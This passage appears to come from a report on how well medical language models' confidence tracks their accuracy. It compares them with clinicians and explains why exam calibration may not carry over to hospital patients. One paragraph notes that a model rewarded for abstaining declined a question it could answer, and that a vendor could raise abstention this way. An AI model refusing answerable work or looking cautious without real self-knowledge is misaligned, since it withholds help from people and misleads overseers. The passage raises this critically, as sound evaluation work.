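Adding wrong options also lowered accuracy when the right answer was listed. Some of this drop is expected, because a guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. If GPT-5.2 had known 80% of the answers and guessed the rest, its accuracy would have fallen from 90% to 85%. It fell to 78.5%, so the extra options seem to have misled the model on some questions it would otherwise have got right. A doctor seeing a new patient starts with far more than four possibilities. A calibrated model's confidence would have fallen along with its accuracy,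 but the experiment recorded only the models' choices, not their confidence.

Guo, Yan and colleagues call the gap between the two kinds of success the "humility deficit" and conclude that it grows with model size. On the JAMA cases, it does grow within some model families, such as Gemma, where it rises from 23 points for the smallest model to 39 for the largest. But a very weak model can't have a large gap, because it gets few questions right. GPT-5.2, the newest model, also breaks the pattern, with a gap of 28 points compared with 39 for GPT-4o. Guo, Yan and colleagues write in their discussion that GPT-5.2 abstained least of all the models, but in their results it abstained most on the JAMA cases.

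### "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance"

The wording of the extra option greatly affected how often GPT-5.2 chose it. When the right answer was missing from the JAMA cases, the model chose "None of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Picking at random among four options would give 25%.

Guo, Yan and colleagues treat the three options as equivalent, since each avoids a wrong answer, and suggest that models avoid options that give them less authority. Part of the difference has a simpler explanation. A model that knows the right answer and sees that it is missing can truthfully choose "None of the above", but "I don't know" would be false. GPT-5.2 was probably often in this position, given its accuracy on the original questions. Still, when "I don't know" was the only one of these options offered,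 it chose a wrong answer in about three-quarters of cases, and those answers were wrong however the option was worded.

In another version, the models could choose either "None of the above" or "I don't know", and were told to choose the second if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. On the JAMA cases, the 17 models on average chose "I don't know" 5% of the time and a wrong answer 71% of the time.

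According to the paper's abstract, merely offering "I don't know" as an option increases wrong answers. This is true of some small models. When they reasoned in writing before answering, the option raised their wrong answers on exam questions by 10 to 30 points. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong answers rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. With 400 questions per set, changes that small could easily be due to chance.

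MetaMedQA, a benchmark by Griot and colleagues (2025), contains 1,373 licensing-style questions that all include the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer." "None of the above" is the correct answer to 115 questions, and "I don't know or cannot answer" is correct for another 162, including 100 about an organ that does not exist. GPT-4o chose the correct option for 46.1% of the first group and 3.7% of the second.

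Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, repeated the test on a much newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which scored 73.9% and 8.6%. The comparison is rough because their prompts differed from the originals, but it suggests that newer models are much better at noticing that an answer is missing and hardly better at recognising a question that nobody could answer.

On the 100 questions about the fictional organ, GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" 9 times and "None of the above" 28 times. The answer key counts "None of the above" as an error, which is a little strict, since rejecting every statement about an organ that doesn't exist seems harmless. But the model gave an ordinary medical answer to the other 63 questions.

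### What happens to the confidence figure

The hospital's rule depends on a confidence threshold, and the model may never be given an "I don't know" option. A model that never abstained could still be safe if its confidence dropped far enough for the hospital to defer the case.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models to answer 500 MedMCQA questions and give a confidence figure for each answer. They then replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

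| 500 questions | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence, right answer listed | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Mean confidence, right answer removed | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Wrong answers, right answer listed | 86 | 108 |
| Wrong answers, right answer removed | 404 | 309 |
| Wrong with confidence of at least 0.8, listed | 17 | 90 |
| Wrong with confidence of at least 0.8, removed | 93 | 214 |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 would have stopped 77% of GPT-5's errors on the altered questions but only 31% of GPT-4o's, making GPT-5 the better of the two for a deferral system. Ranking them by abstention alone would have favored GPT-4o, which abstained on 38% of the altered questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5's confident errors still rose from 17 to 93. The open model Mistral-7B did far worse. Its average confidence was almost 100%, and all but one of its 381 wrong answers on the altered questions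 reached the threshold.

GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.600, which slightly overstates the problem. The scoring counted an abstention as a right answer, so if GPT-5 abstained with low confidence, which would be sensible, the ECE counted that response as underconfident. Something like this probably happened, because the ECE is higher than the overall gap of 0.499 between confidence and accuracy, which is possible only if some answers were underconfident.

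GPT-6 Sol's confidence on MetaMedQA was less useful than GPT-5's. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked it for a probability for each of the six options, and it gave its chosen option at least 0.9 on 93% of the questions. A hospital using the vendor's threshold would have accepted all of those answers, 14% of which (180) were wrong. GPT-6 Sol made only 59 errors on the questions with an ordinary right answer, so at least 121 of the 180 confident errors were on the 277 questions without one. A calibration chart based only on the ordinary questions would have left out most of the confident errors.

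A higher threshold would have helped. When the threshold was high enough to accept only about 53% of the questions, GPT-6 Sol got 94.2% of the accepted questions right. Jev, a model trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities, had similar accuracy at about the same coverage. Jev had a much lower ECE on these questions (0.063 against 0.146), but this gave it no advantage once the thresholds were adjusted. The vendor would need to include unanswerable questions when choosing the threshold, and 90% would probably be too low for a model like GPT-6 Sol.

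### Withholding findings

Removing facts from the case is closer to what happens in a clinic than removing the right answer, since a patient may not mention a symptom and a test result may not be back yet. It also leaves the original answer key valid, so the tester can measure how accurate the model remains and check whether its confidence has fallen to match.

The subtitle of *When Confidence Fails* mentions missing clinical information, but Tahermazandarani and colleagues left all the facts in the cases and only added warnings. The strongest warning told the model that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. GPT-5's confidence went from 0.81 to 0.80 and its accuracy from 82.8% to 83.6%. The researchers count the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But a calibrated model should have left its confidence where it was, because all the facts were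 still there and the model was right about as often.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to find and delete the details needed to reach the answer in questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. In the resulting benchmark, MedAbstain, the models under test answered four versions of each question, with and without those details and with and without an option to abstain.

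They measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which uses the probabilities the model gives each option to build a set of plausible answers. The method sets the cut-off for inclusion on a separate group of questions so that the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. The set ranges from one option when the model is confident to several when it is uncertain. Removing the details enlarged the sets only a little, while adding the option to abstain enlarged them more. Some of the second increase may have occurred simply because there was one more option to include.

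The small effect of missing details on confidence is worrying, but it doesn't prove poor calibration. The answer options give clues, so a model may still pick the right answer when the finding meant to point to it is missing. If so, its confidence should not fall much.

Machcha and colleagues therefore had people review a sample of the altered questions. The reviewers usually rated the deleted information as essential, and in 38 of 49 cases they judged that abstaining was the medically appropriate choice. The model abstained in 5 of those 38 cases, or 13% (95% interval about 6% to 27%), and in 2of the other 11. The sample is small, but even at the top of the interval, the model would still answer most of the questions on which the reviewers favored abstaining.

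Showing the models worked examples or having them reason step by step barely changed how often they abstained, and turning on the Qwen models' "thinking" mode made them abstain slightly less, even though all three methods often help on other tasks.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) built MedQAbstain, a benchmark that deletes the right answer and adds the option "I abstain", which is described to the model as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. They report that leading models rarely abstained, even in the most extreme version of the test, which hid the question and showed only the options.

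Abstaining is not always the best response to a missing fact, since a system that can ask for the fact may do better.

### Asking for a diagnosis without a list

The tester can also delete all the options and ask the model to name the diagnosis. DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult cases from medical journals, has versions with and without options. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report that OpenAI's older model o1 got 61.9% of the cases right with four options and 31.1% without them. If o1 had been perfectly calibrated with the options and equally confident without them, it would have been overconfident by about 31 percentage points on the version without options.

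Doctors usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Researchers can check calibration for these lists too. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a 60% probability, a clot in the lung 25% and heart failure 10%. If the model is well calibrated, then over many lists like this one, the true diagnosis will be among the three 95% of the time, and the first will be right 60% of the time. A hospital would also want to know which diagnoses the lists leave out, because missing a clot in the lung is more dangerous than missing a cold.

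In *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues (2026), from Marc Succi's group at Mass General Brigham, reported testing language models on clinical reasoning tasks using 29 case vignettes. Guo, Yan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models with expert-level exam scores perform poorly on differential diagnosis. Twenty-nine cases can be enough to show a large drop in performance, but far too few for a reliability diagram. A larger test would take more work than the other alterations, because a person or another model has to decide whether, for example, "viral pneumonia" counts as a match for "influenza".

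### Is this uncertainty or just an odd format?

A vendor could object that these tests measure how a model handles strange instructions. Exam guidelines discourage "None of the above", so a model has probably seen few questions where that was the right choice. Exam takers also expect every question to have an answer, so it is sensible for them to pick the best remaining option.

There is good evidence for this objection. GPT-5.2's abstention rate on the same cases ranged from 20% to 50% depending on the wording. On MetaMedQA, GPT-4o's score for choosing "I don't know" rose from 3.7% to between 44% and 52% when the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable. These changes in wording didn't affect either model's medical knowledge, so the 3.7% mostly reflected how GPT-4o interpreted the task. More generally, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* tested 21 models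 on questions with four kinds of structural change and found that test design strongly affected the results.

Developers can also train a model to abstain without making it better at judging what it knows. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a model that was rewarded for abstaining appropriately. When asked what a vaccine vial monitor indicates, the model chose "I Don't Know" because the question lacked context, even though the right answer was among the options. The paper presents this as a correct abstention. A vendor could raise its model's abstention rate this way and only defer questions that the model could have answered.

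So a low abstention rate is weak evidence that a model's confidence is wrong. Several of the other results hold up better:

- The confidence figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4o do not depend on whether the model chose to abstain. A model that picks the best remaining option as an exam strategy can still give it a low probability, and GPT-4o usually didn't.
- GPT-6 Sol could have spread its probability over six options, including "None of the above" and "I don't know". It made at least 121 errors with a confidence of 0.9 or more on questions with no ordinary right answer. Nobody had warned it about such questions, but nobody will warn it about an unusual patient either.
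- The fall in accuracy when options are added or removed involves no abstention at all.
- In the MedAbstain review, people judged on medical grounds that the model should have abstained. The low rate of abstention may still be partly due to the format, but the need to abstain was not.

The hidden-question result from Cocchieri and colleagues is harder to interpret. The prompt made the stakes clear, which weakens the objection, but a model given only a list of options may still treat the task as a guessing game. In that case, its stated confidence would be more informative than its choice.

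If a one-sentence warning in the prompt can raise abstention more than tenfold, the hospital's vendor should include it and retest the model. The vendor should also report how often the warned model abstains on ordinary questions, since a model that abstained on half of all questions would also score about 50%.

### Testing the vendor's model

The hospital can ask the vendor to repeat its calibration test on altered questions, using the model version, prompt and source of confidence that the hospital plans to use with patients. The vendor should mix the altered questions at random with ordinary ones, so that the model can't succeed by treating every question as a trick. It should then report how many questions of each kind pass the 90% threshold and how many of the accepted answers are wrong. A single ECE for both kinds would be misleading, because it would depend on how many altered questions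 the vendor included.

The alteration should match the planned use. If the model will select from a fixed menu, such as triage levels or diagnosis codes, deleting the right option directly tests how it responds when no entry is suitable. If it will write its own diagnosis, the vendor should remove the options and withhold findings. Clinicians should check a sample of the edited cases, because human reviewers found that abstention was not warranted in 11 of the 49 edited cases they checked for MedAbstain. A drop in confidence on such cases could be a fault in the model.

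## How well clinicians' confidence tracks their accuracy

A vendor whose model does badly on the altered questions can still argue that doctors are overconfident too, and that a hospital shouldn't hold a model to a higher standard than its own staff. Research on diagnostic error helps us judge this argument by giving some idea of the standard a model has to beat. It can also help us check, at least in humans, whether confidence on written cases predicts confidence with patients.

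### Confidence on written cases

In an online experiment, 118 American internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case had four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage, the internists listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

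If these ratings are converted to percentages, the internists were overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. A rating of 6 out of 10 may not mean a 60% probability, though, and there were only two harder cases. Still, confidence barely fell on the harder cases while accuracy fell sharply, which is hard to explain by the choice of scale. Language models show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect, on exam questions. Overconfidence could affect patients, because the more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests.

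Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, measured confidence by asking participants how likely they would be to seek help, which is closer to deferral. They gave 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists nine difficult cases each, from a pool of 36. Participants gave the rating after listing possible diagnoses, and a list counted as right if it included the true diagnosis anywhere.

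Friedman and colleagues measured the match between confidence and correctness with kappa, which compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For all participants, the kappa between confidence and correctness was 0.314. If they had been right in half of the cases and confident in half, this would mean that confidence and correctness agreed in about 66% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

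When participants' confidence didn't match their accuracy, they were usually underconfident. Overconfidence accounted for 41% of mismatches among residents, 36% among faculty and 25% among students. In the rest, the participant had listed the true diagnosis but would probably have asked for help. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found overconfidence in 17% of all cases. The scoring probably contributed to this pattern, because counting a whole list as correct if it included the true diagnosis made overconfidence less likely.

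Experience did not clearly improve calibration. Kappa was 0.349 for students, 0.227 for residents and 0.285 for faculty. The students may have scored highest because the cases were too hard for them and they knew they were guessing. But students were the most overconfident group in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (2026), which checked answers against biopsy-supported diagnoses. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* and found that calibration did not always improve with experience, though experienced clinicians seemed better at recognizing complex cases and adjusting their confidence.

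Clinicians' confidence can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents' confidence was about 12 points higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. The average gap for the 12 language models tested on exam questions in 2025 was under two points, although the cases and the ways of asking for confidence differed.

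*Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026) surveyed anaesthesiology residents, who answered 13 knowledge questions and were confident in 64% of their answers. They were right 90.8% of the time when confident and 63.3% of the time otherwise. These figures imply that a rule deferring every answer they were not confident in would have caught about 69% of their errors. The same kind of rule would have caught almost none of Gemini 2.0 Pro's errors on the Chinese nursing exam.

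The residents got 81% of their answers right and were underconfident overall, but about half of them made at least one confident error. The questions covered one narrow subject and did not require a diagnosis.

### Estimating the probability of disease

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked clinicians how likely a patient was to have a disease, rather than how confident they were in their own answers. Of the 723 primary care practitioners invited, 553 completed the survey. Each estimated the probability of four conditions before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table compares the median estimates with the ranges an expert panel drew from published evidence.

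| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (evidence 25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every estimate was too high, and Morgan and colleagues trace most of the error to the estimates made before testing. A practitioner who started at an 80% probability of pneumonia and gave a positive X-ray the weight the evidence supports would still end up at 91%. The practitioners also misjudged some tests. Their answers implied that a positive stress test multiplies the odds of heart disease by 21, but the evidence supports a factor of 2 to 2.7. For urine cultures, the weight they typically gave the result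 matched the evidence.

These overestimates could lead to unnecessary treatment. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia, and 78% would have treated the heart patient after a positive stress test.

The survey is weaker evidence about calibration than it may appear from the table. The correct probabilities came from published studies and the panel's judgment, not from following up patients. More than half of the respondents were residents, and participants' comments suggested that many do not think in probabilities. A doctor who writes "80%" may mean only that pneumonia is the leading diagnosis and deserves treatment.

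### Does feedback improve calibration?

Doctors often don't learn whether their diagnoses were right, so feedback is an obvious remedy for poor calibration. Staal, Katarya and colleagues tested this remedy on 125 Dutch interns, 116 of whom finished the experiment (*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 2023). The interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also got the correct diagnosis and an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

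| Feedback | Accuracy on new X-rays | Mean confidence (0–10) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| With explanation | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

Staal and colleagues concluded that feedback improved interns' calibration, which they measured with R², a measure of how closely confidence and accuracy rise and fall together. But R² does not measure calibration as defined here, because interns who were all overconfident by exactly 30 points would have a perfect R². The average gap between confidence and accuracy did narrow, from about 8 points without feedback to between 1 and 4 points with it, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The interns may therefore have become better at reading X-rays without becoming better at judging their own answers. Feedback made no difference to R² on the difficult X-rays, but the test included only two.

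*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) tested feedback on harder written cases and found no overall benefit. About half of the 69 general practice residents saw the correct diagnosis after each of 12 cases, and the rest got no feedback. Feedback hardly changed overconfidence on wrong answers, but it made residents more underconfident on right ones. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that seeing their mistakes made the residents more cautious about every case. Temperature scaling has a similar effect on a model, lowering its confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

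### Confidence with real patients

Studies of real patients rarely measure calibration. Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 77 studies, of which 44 used written cases and 13 collected confidence ratings during actual care. Only 33 of the 77 analyzed calibration, and 20 did not measure accuracy, mostly because nobody had established the patient's true diagnosis.

There is even less evidence on whether the same clinicians are similarly calibrated on paper and in practice. Aiyer and colleagues mention one study in which nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on a written case. A well-calibrated person would also be less confident on a harder task, but the drop in both measures is little help in judging whether confidence fell by the right amount. The simulation also did not involve real patients.

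*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009) comes closer to the question because it followed physicians treating outpatients with possible pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, as Morgan's respondents did on paper 40 years later. But they responded appropriately to differences in how informative the symptoms were, which suggests that they could tell more likely cases from less likely ones. Their estimates could therefore have helped to rank patients, even though an estimate of 90% would not have meant a 90% chance of pneumonia. The study covered only one disease in one clinic, and medicine has changed a great deal since then.

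*Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries* (Wohlgemut, Marsden and colleagues, 2023) covers 947 trauma patients in London. Experienced doctors had examined them at the scene without scans and written down the serious injuries they suspected. The researchers counted "possibly" or a question mark as uncertainty, and "probably" or no qualifier as certainty. They compared these notes with later scans, operations and post-mortem findings.

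The odds of overdiagnosis were about six times as high when a doctor had recorded doubt (odds ratio 6.42, 95% interval 4.63 to 8.99). But recorded doubt did not predict missed injuries (odds ratio 0.92, 0.67 to 1.26). The doctors missed 30% of life-threatening head injuries and 76% of unstable pelvic fractures, although "missed" means only that they did not write the injury down. They may still have treated it correctly.

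Part of the explanation may be that doctors can't express doubt about an injury they don't suspect. A model could fail in the same way. If a patient has pneumonia and a clot in the lung, the model might correctly diagnose pneumonia with 95% confidence and never mention the clot. The case would pass the hospital's threshold and would count as a success in a calibration test that scored only the diagnosis given. Exam questions with one keyed answer are unlikely to reveal this problem.

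Autopsies can reveal errors that nobody suspected while the patient was alive. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, reviewed 126 autopsies from an intensive care unit and grouped the cases by how certain the diagnosis was before death. The autopsies revealed fatal but potentially treatable errors in 8.7% of cases with complete certainty, 10.0% with minor uncertainty and 10.5% with major uncertainty. Cameron and colleagues found a similarly small difference when they asked physicians whether they would have requested an autopsy. The autopsy failed to confirm the main diagnosis in 15% of the cases where they said yes and 14% of those where they said no.

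Podbregar and colleagues conclude that certainty did not predict the autopsy findings. However, the study found only 12 treatable fatal errors, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the three groups. It also included fewer than half of the patients who died and none who survived. Correct, confident diagnoses that saved a patient's life are therefore missing from the data, so the study cannot show how reliable certainty was across the whole unit.

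Everyday hospital notes provide even less evidence of how well doctors' confidence tracks their accuracy. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2021) examined the notes for 850 emergency admissions to a London hospital. Doctors recorded a single diagnosis in 420 of them, and expressed no uncertainty about 74% of those diagnoses. This is weak evidence of overconfidence, because 83 of the 420 "diagnoses" were only a symptom, a physical sign or a laboratory result. A doctor who writes "chest pain" for a patient with chest pain has no reason to add "probably". Doctors expressed uncertainty in 80% of the notes that listed several diagnoses, and in about 54% of all 850.

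Chen and colleagues could not link the notes to the diagnoses at discharge, so they could not tell whether the diagnoses doctors were certain about were right more often. They suggest adding a field to the electronic record where doctors rate their certainty from 1 to 10. Without something like this, a hospital cannot plot a calibration curve for its own doctors and compare it with the vendor's chart.

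Studies using written cases and studies of real patients both found that doctors tend to overestimate the probability of pneumonia, but they tested different doctors on different patients. We therefore cannot tell how well clinicians' confidence on written cases predicts their confidence with patients, and the vendor cannot cite doctors as evidence that calibration carries over from written cases to practice.

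### How often clinicians are wrong

Staal and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors affect 12 million US adults a year. But a hospital needs figures for the setting where it would use the model, and those vary greatly, partly because researchers count different things.

*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (Lin, Burke and colleagues, 2025) looked for Medicare patients who went home from an emergency department and then needed emergency hospital care within nine days. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) relied on chart reviews. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* checked emergency doctors' preliminary diagnoses of patients with acute abdominal pain.

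| Setting | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency hospitalizations (Lin and colleagues) | A recent discharge from an emergency department | 3.2% of 302,837 |
| Medical inpatients (*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors*) | A diagnostic error found by chart review | 15% of 347 |
| Intensive care deaths with an autopsy (Podbregar and colleagues) | A missed diagnosis that would probably have changed treatment and outcome | 9.5% of 126 |
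| Acute abdominal pain in an emergency department (*Impact of Clinical Experience*) | A wrong preliminary diagnosis | 42–46%, depending on the doctor's grade |

The 3% and 46% figures are not the rates at which emergency doctors wrongly send patients home and wrongly treat abdominal pain. Lin and colleagues started from hospitalizations, so their 3% is not a share of emergency visits. It also leaves out patients whose missed condition resolved on its own or who died of it at home, and it may include patients whose condition developed after they left. The 46% for abdominal pain counts every wrong first impression, including those that later tests corrected before they caused harm.

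A vendor could make almost any model look good by comparing it with the 46%. The fairest comparison is with the error rate of the hospital's own clinicians at the point when the model would act, using the same information and the same definition of an error.

### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

Each method of checking a diagnosis misses some errors. Autopsies examine the body directly, but they cover only patients who died. Podbregar and colleagues found that doctors requested them more often for younger patients and when the diagnosis was uncertain. A chart review can use only what somebody recorded. If a doctor never ordered the scan that would have shown a clot, the chart may contain nothing to contradict the wrong diagnosis.

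A senior colleague's opinion is easier to get but less independent. In *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, residents' final diagnoses matched the senior physician's in 51 of 55 cases (93%). The residents had rated 67% of their final diagnoses "practically certain". The 93% figure measures agreement within a team, and both doctors could have been wrong about the same patient.

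Mistakes in the reference diagnosis can make a model's calibration look worse or better than it is. Suppose a model gives 1,000 diagnoses, each with 90% confidence, and exactly 900 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the reference diagnosis is wrong for 50 of the patients.

- If those 50 are all patients the model diagnosed correctly, only 850 of its answers match the reference. The model appears to be 85% accurate and therefore overconfident.
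- If the model made the same 50 mistakes as the reference, 950 answers match. The model appears to be 95% accurate and underconfident.

The second pattern is more dangerous for a hospital. It could easily arise if the model reads the same notes as the doctor who made the reference diagnosis, because a misleading note can lead both to the same wrong answer. It is even more likely if the doctor sees the model's answer first. The mistakes that the model shares with the doctors are then not counted as errors, however confident the model was.

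A larger study does not fix this, because the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of cases. The hospital would need a reference that relies on different information, such as a biopsy, a later scan or several months of follow-up, for at least a random sample of the accepted cases.

### What the model has to beat

The figures above describe clinicians' errors on all their patients in a given setting. Under selective deferral, the model would handle only the cases it was confident about, and these are probably easier for doctors too. Comparing the model's error rate on accepted cases with the doctors' overall error rate would therefore overstate how well the model performs relative to doctors.

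Suppose a hospital's doctors are wrong about 15% of 1,000 patients, and the model accepts 500 of these patients and is wrong about 5% of them. The model's error rate is a third of the doctors', but the two rates cover different groups of patients. If the doctors are wrong about 3% of the accepted patients and 27% of the others, giving the accepted patients to the model raises the number of errors on them from 15 to 25. To detect this, the hospital needs diagnoses from both the doctors and the model for the same accepted patients, each made without seeing the other's.

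The comparison should also reflect how doctors work, with tests, colleagues and follow-up visits that most written-case studies leave out. Aiyer and colleagues found only one study of confidence in group decisions, in which a multidisciplinary panel was better calibrated than a single clinician. A hospital that already discusses difficult cases in teams should not use a single doctor's calibration on written cases as its standard.

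The vendor is still right that clinicians' self-assessment is a weak safeguard. Friedman and colleagues conclude that systems for reducing medical errors cannot rely only on clinicians to recognize when they need help. This is a good argument for giving doctors unrequested second opinions. It is a much weaker argument for letting a model handle patients alone, because the model itself would then have to detect when it needed help.

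### Why exam scores count for doctors

The vendor may also point out that hospitals already trust exams. Doctors must pass them before they can practice, and there is evidence that their scores predict their patients' outcomes.

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), the largest recent study, covered 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and 455,120 hospitalizations of Medicare patients. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam had a 7-day death rate 8.0% lower (95% interval 3.1% to 13.0%) than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and were 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days.

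These are relative differences. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction is roughly one fewer death per 360 hospitalizations. That would be a worthwhile benefit across a health system. At 30 days, the relative difference in deaths was smaller, at 3.5%, and readmissions did not differ.

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link for the US licensing exam. The study covered 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania with one of five common conditions, including heart failure and pneumonia. A physician score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% interval 1% to 11%). But differences between physicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals.

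Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the certification exam, and Abulela and colleagues did their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners, the organization behind the other exam. ABIM's announcement, *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), says "You can draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes, which is too strong a claim for an observational study. Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' characteristics, so the link is reasonably convincing, but high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways that help patients.

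The result does not carry over to a model because of those other differences. Every doctor in Gray's study had finished residency, which means years of examining patients under supervision. Among doctors with this training, those who knew more tended to have better outcomes. The study included nobody who had passed the exam without the training, as the vendor's model has. People usually learn the exam material alongside skills that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient looks worse than an hour ago. A language model can learn to answer the questions from text alone, so its score is weaker evidence that it has those skills.

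Gray and colleagues also looked at the ratings that residency programs gave doctors on skills such as patient care and professionalism, and found no link between those ratings and patients' outcomes. The vendor could reasonably argue that the exam may be what matters, since exam scores do predict outcomes. But the ratings cover only doctors who completed the training, so they can't show what would happen without it. They may also be poor measures of those skills. The estimate was imprecise as well, and is compatible with anything from 5% lower to 11% higher mortality for highly rated doctors.

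Doctors are also supervised after the exam. In the abdominal pain study, the most junior doctors contacted a consultant in 34% of their cases during the baseline period, and doctors one grade above them did so in 12%. The two groups' diagnoses were right about equally often. Some of the benefit patients got from these doctors' knowledge may have depended on a consultant being available to correct them, whereas the vendor proposes that nobody check the model's accepted cases.

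Finally, both studies of exam scores measured how many questions doctors got right but did not measure their confidence. So even for doctors, they provide no evidence that good calibration on an exam leads to better patient outcomes, or that it can show which patients someone may safely treat alone.

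## Correcting for a different mix of patients

The vendor's model can be well calibrated on exam questions but poorly calibrated in the hospital, even if nobody changes the model or its prompt, because calibration also depends on the cases. Case mix is the make-up of a group of patients by disease, severity, typicality and available information. A case-mix shift is a difference in case mix between the test and the hospital.

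A disease may be rarer among the hospital's patients than on the exam. The patients who have it may look less typical, and their records may omit or misstate findings that an exam question would have supplied. A simple formula can correct for differences in how common a disease is, but atypical patients and poor records are harder to correct for.

### When a disease is rarer than on the exam

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a disease *D* after a doctor or a model has seen the findings *F*. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it:

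$$\frac{P(D \mid F)}{P(\text{not } D \mid F)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(F \mid D)}{P(F \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common the findings are in patients with and without the disease.

Suppose half of the relevant exam cases have the disease, so the starting odds are 1. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9, so the findings must have a likelihood ratio of 9. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, the starting odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.184, which is a probability of about 16%. A model that still reports 90% for clinic patients with the same findings is overconfident by about 74 percentage points.

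The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 patients, with a finding that occurs in 45% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it.

| Per 10,000 patients | Exam (50% have the disease) | Clinic (2% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present, disease present | 2,250 | 90 |
| Finding present, disease absent | 250 | 490 |
| Chance of disease if the finding is present | 90% | 16% |
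| Chance of no disease if the finding is absent | 63% | 99% |

The last row shows that some of the model's confidences would be too low. If the model kept its exam confidences, the hospital's 90% threshold would accept the model's answers for the 580 patients with the finding, 490 of whom do not have the disease. It would defer the other 9,420, although the model's answer of "no disease" is right for almost all of them.

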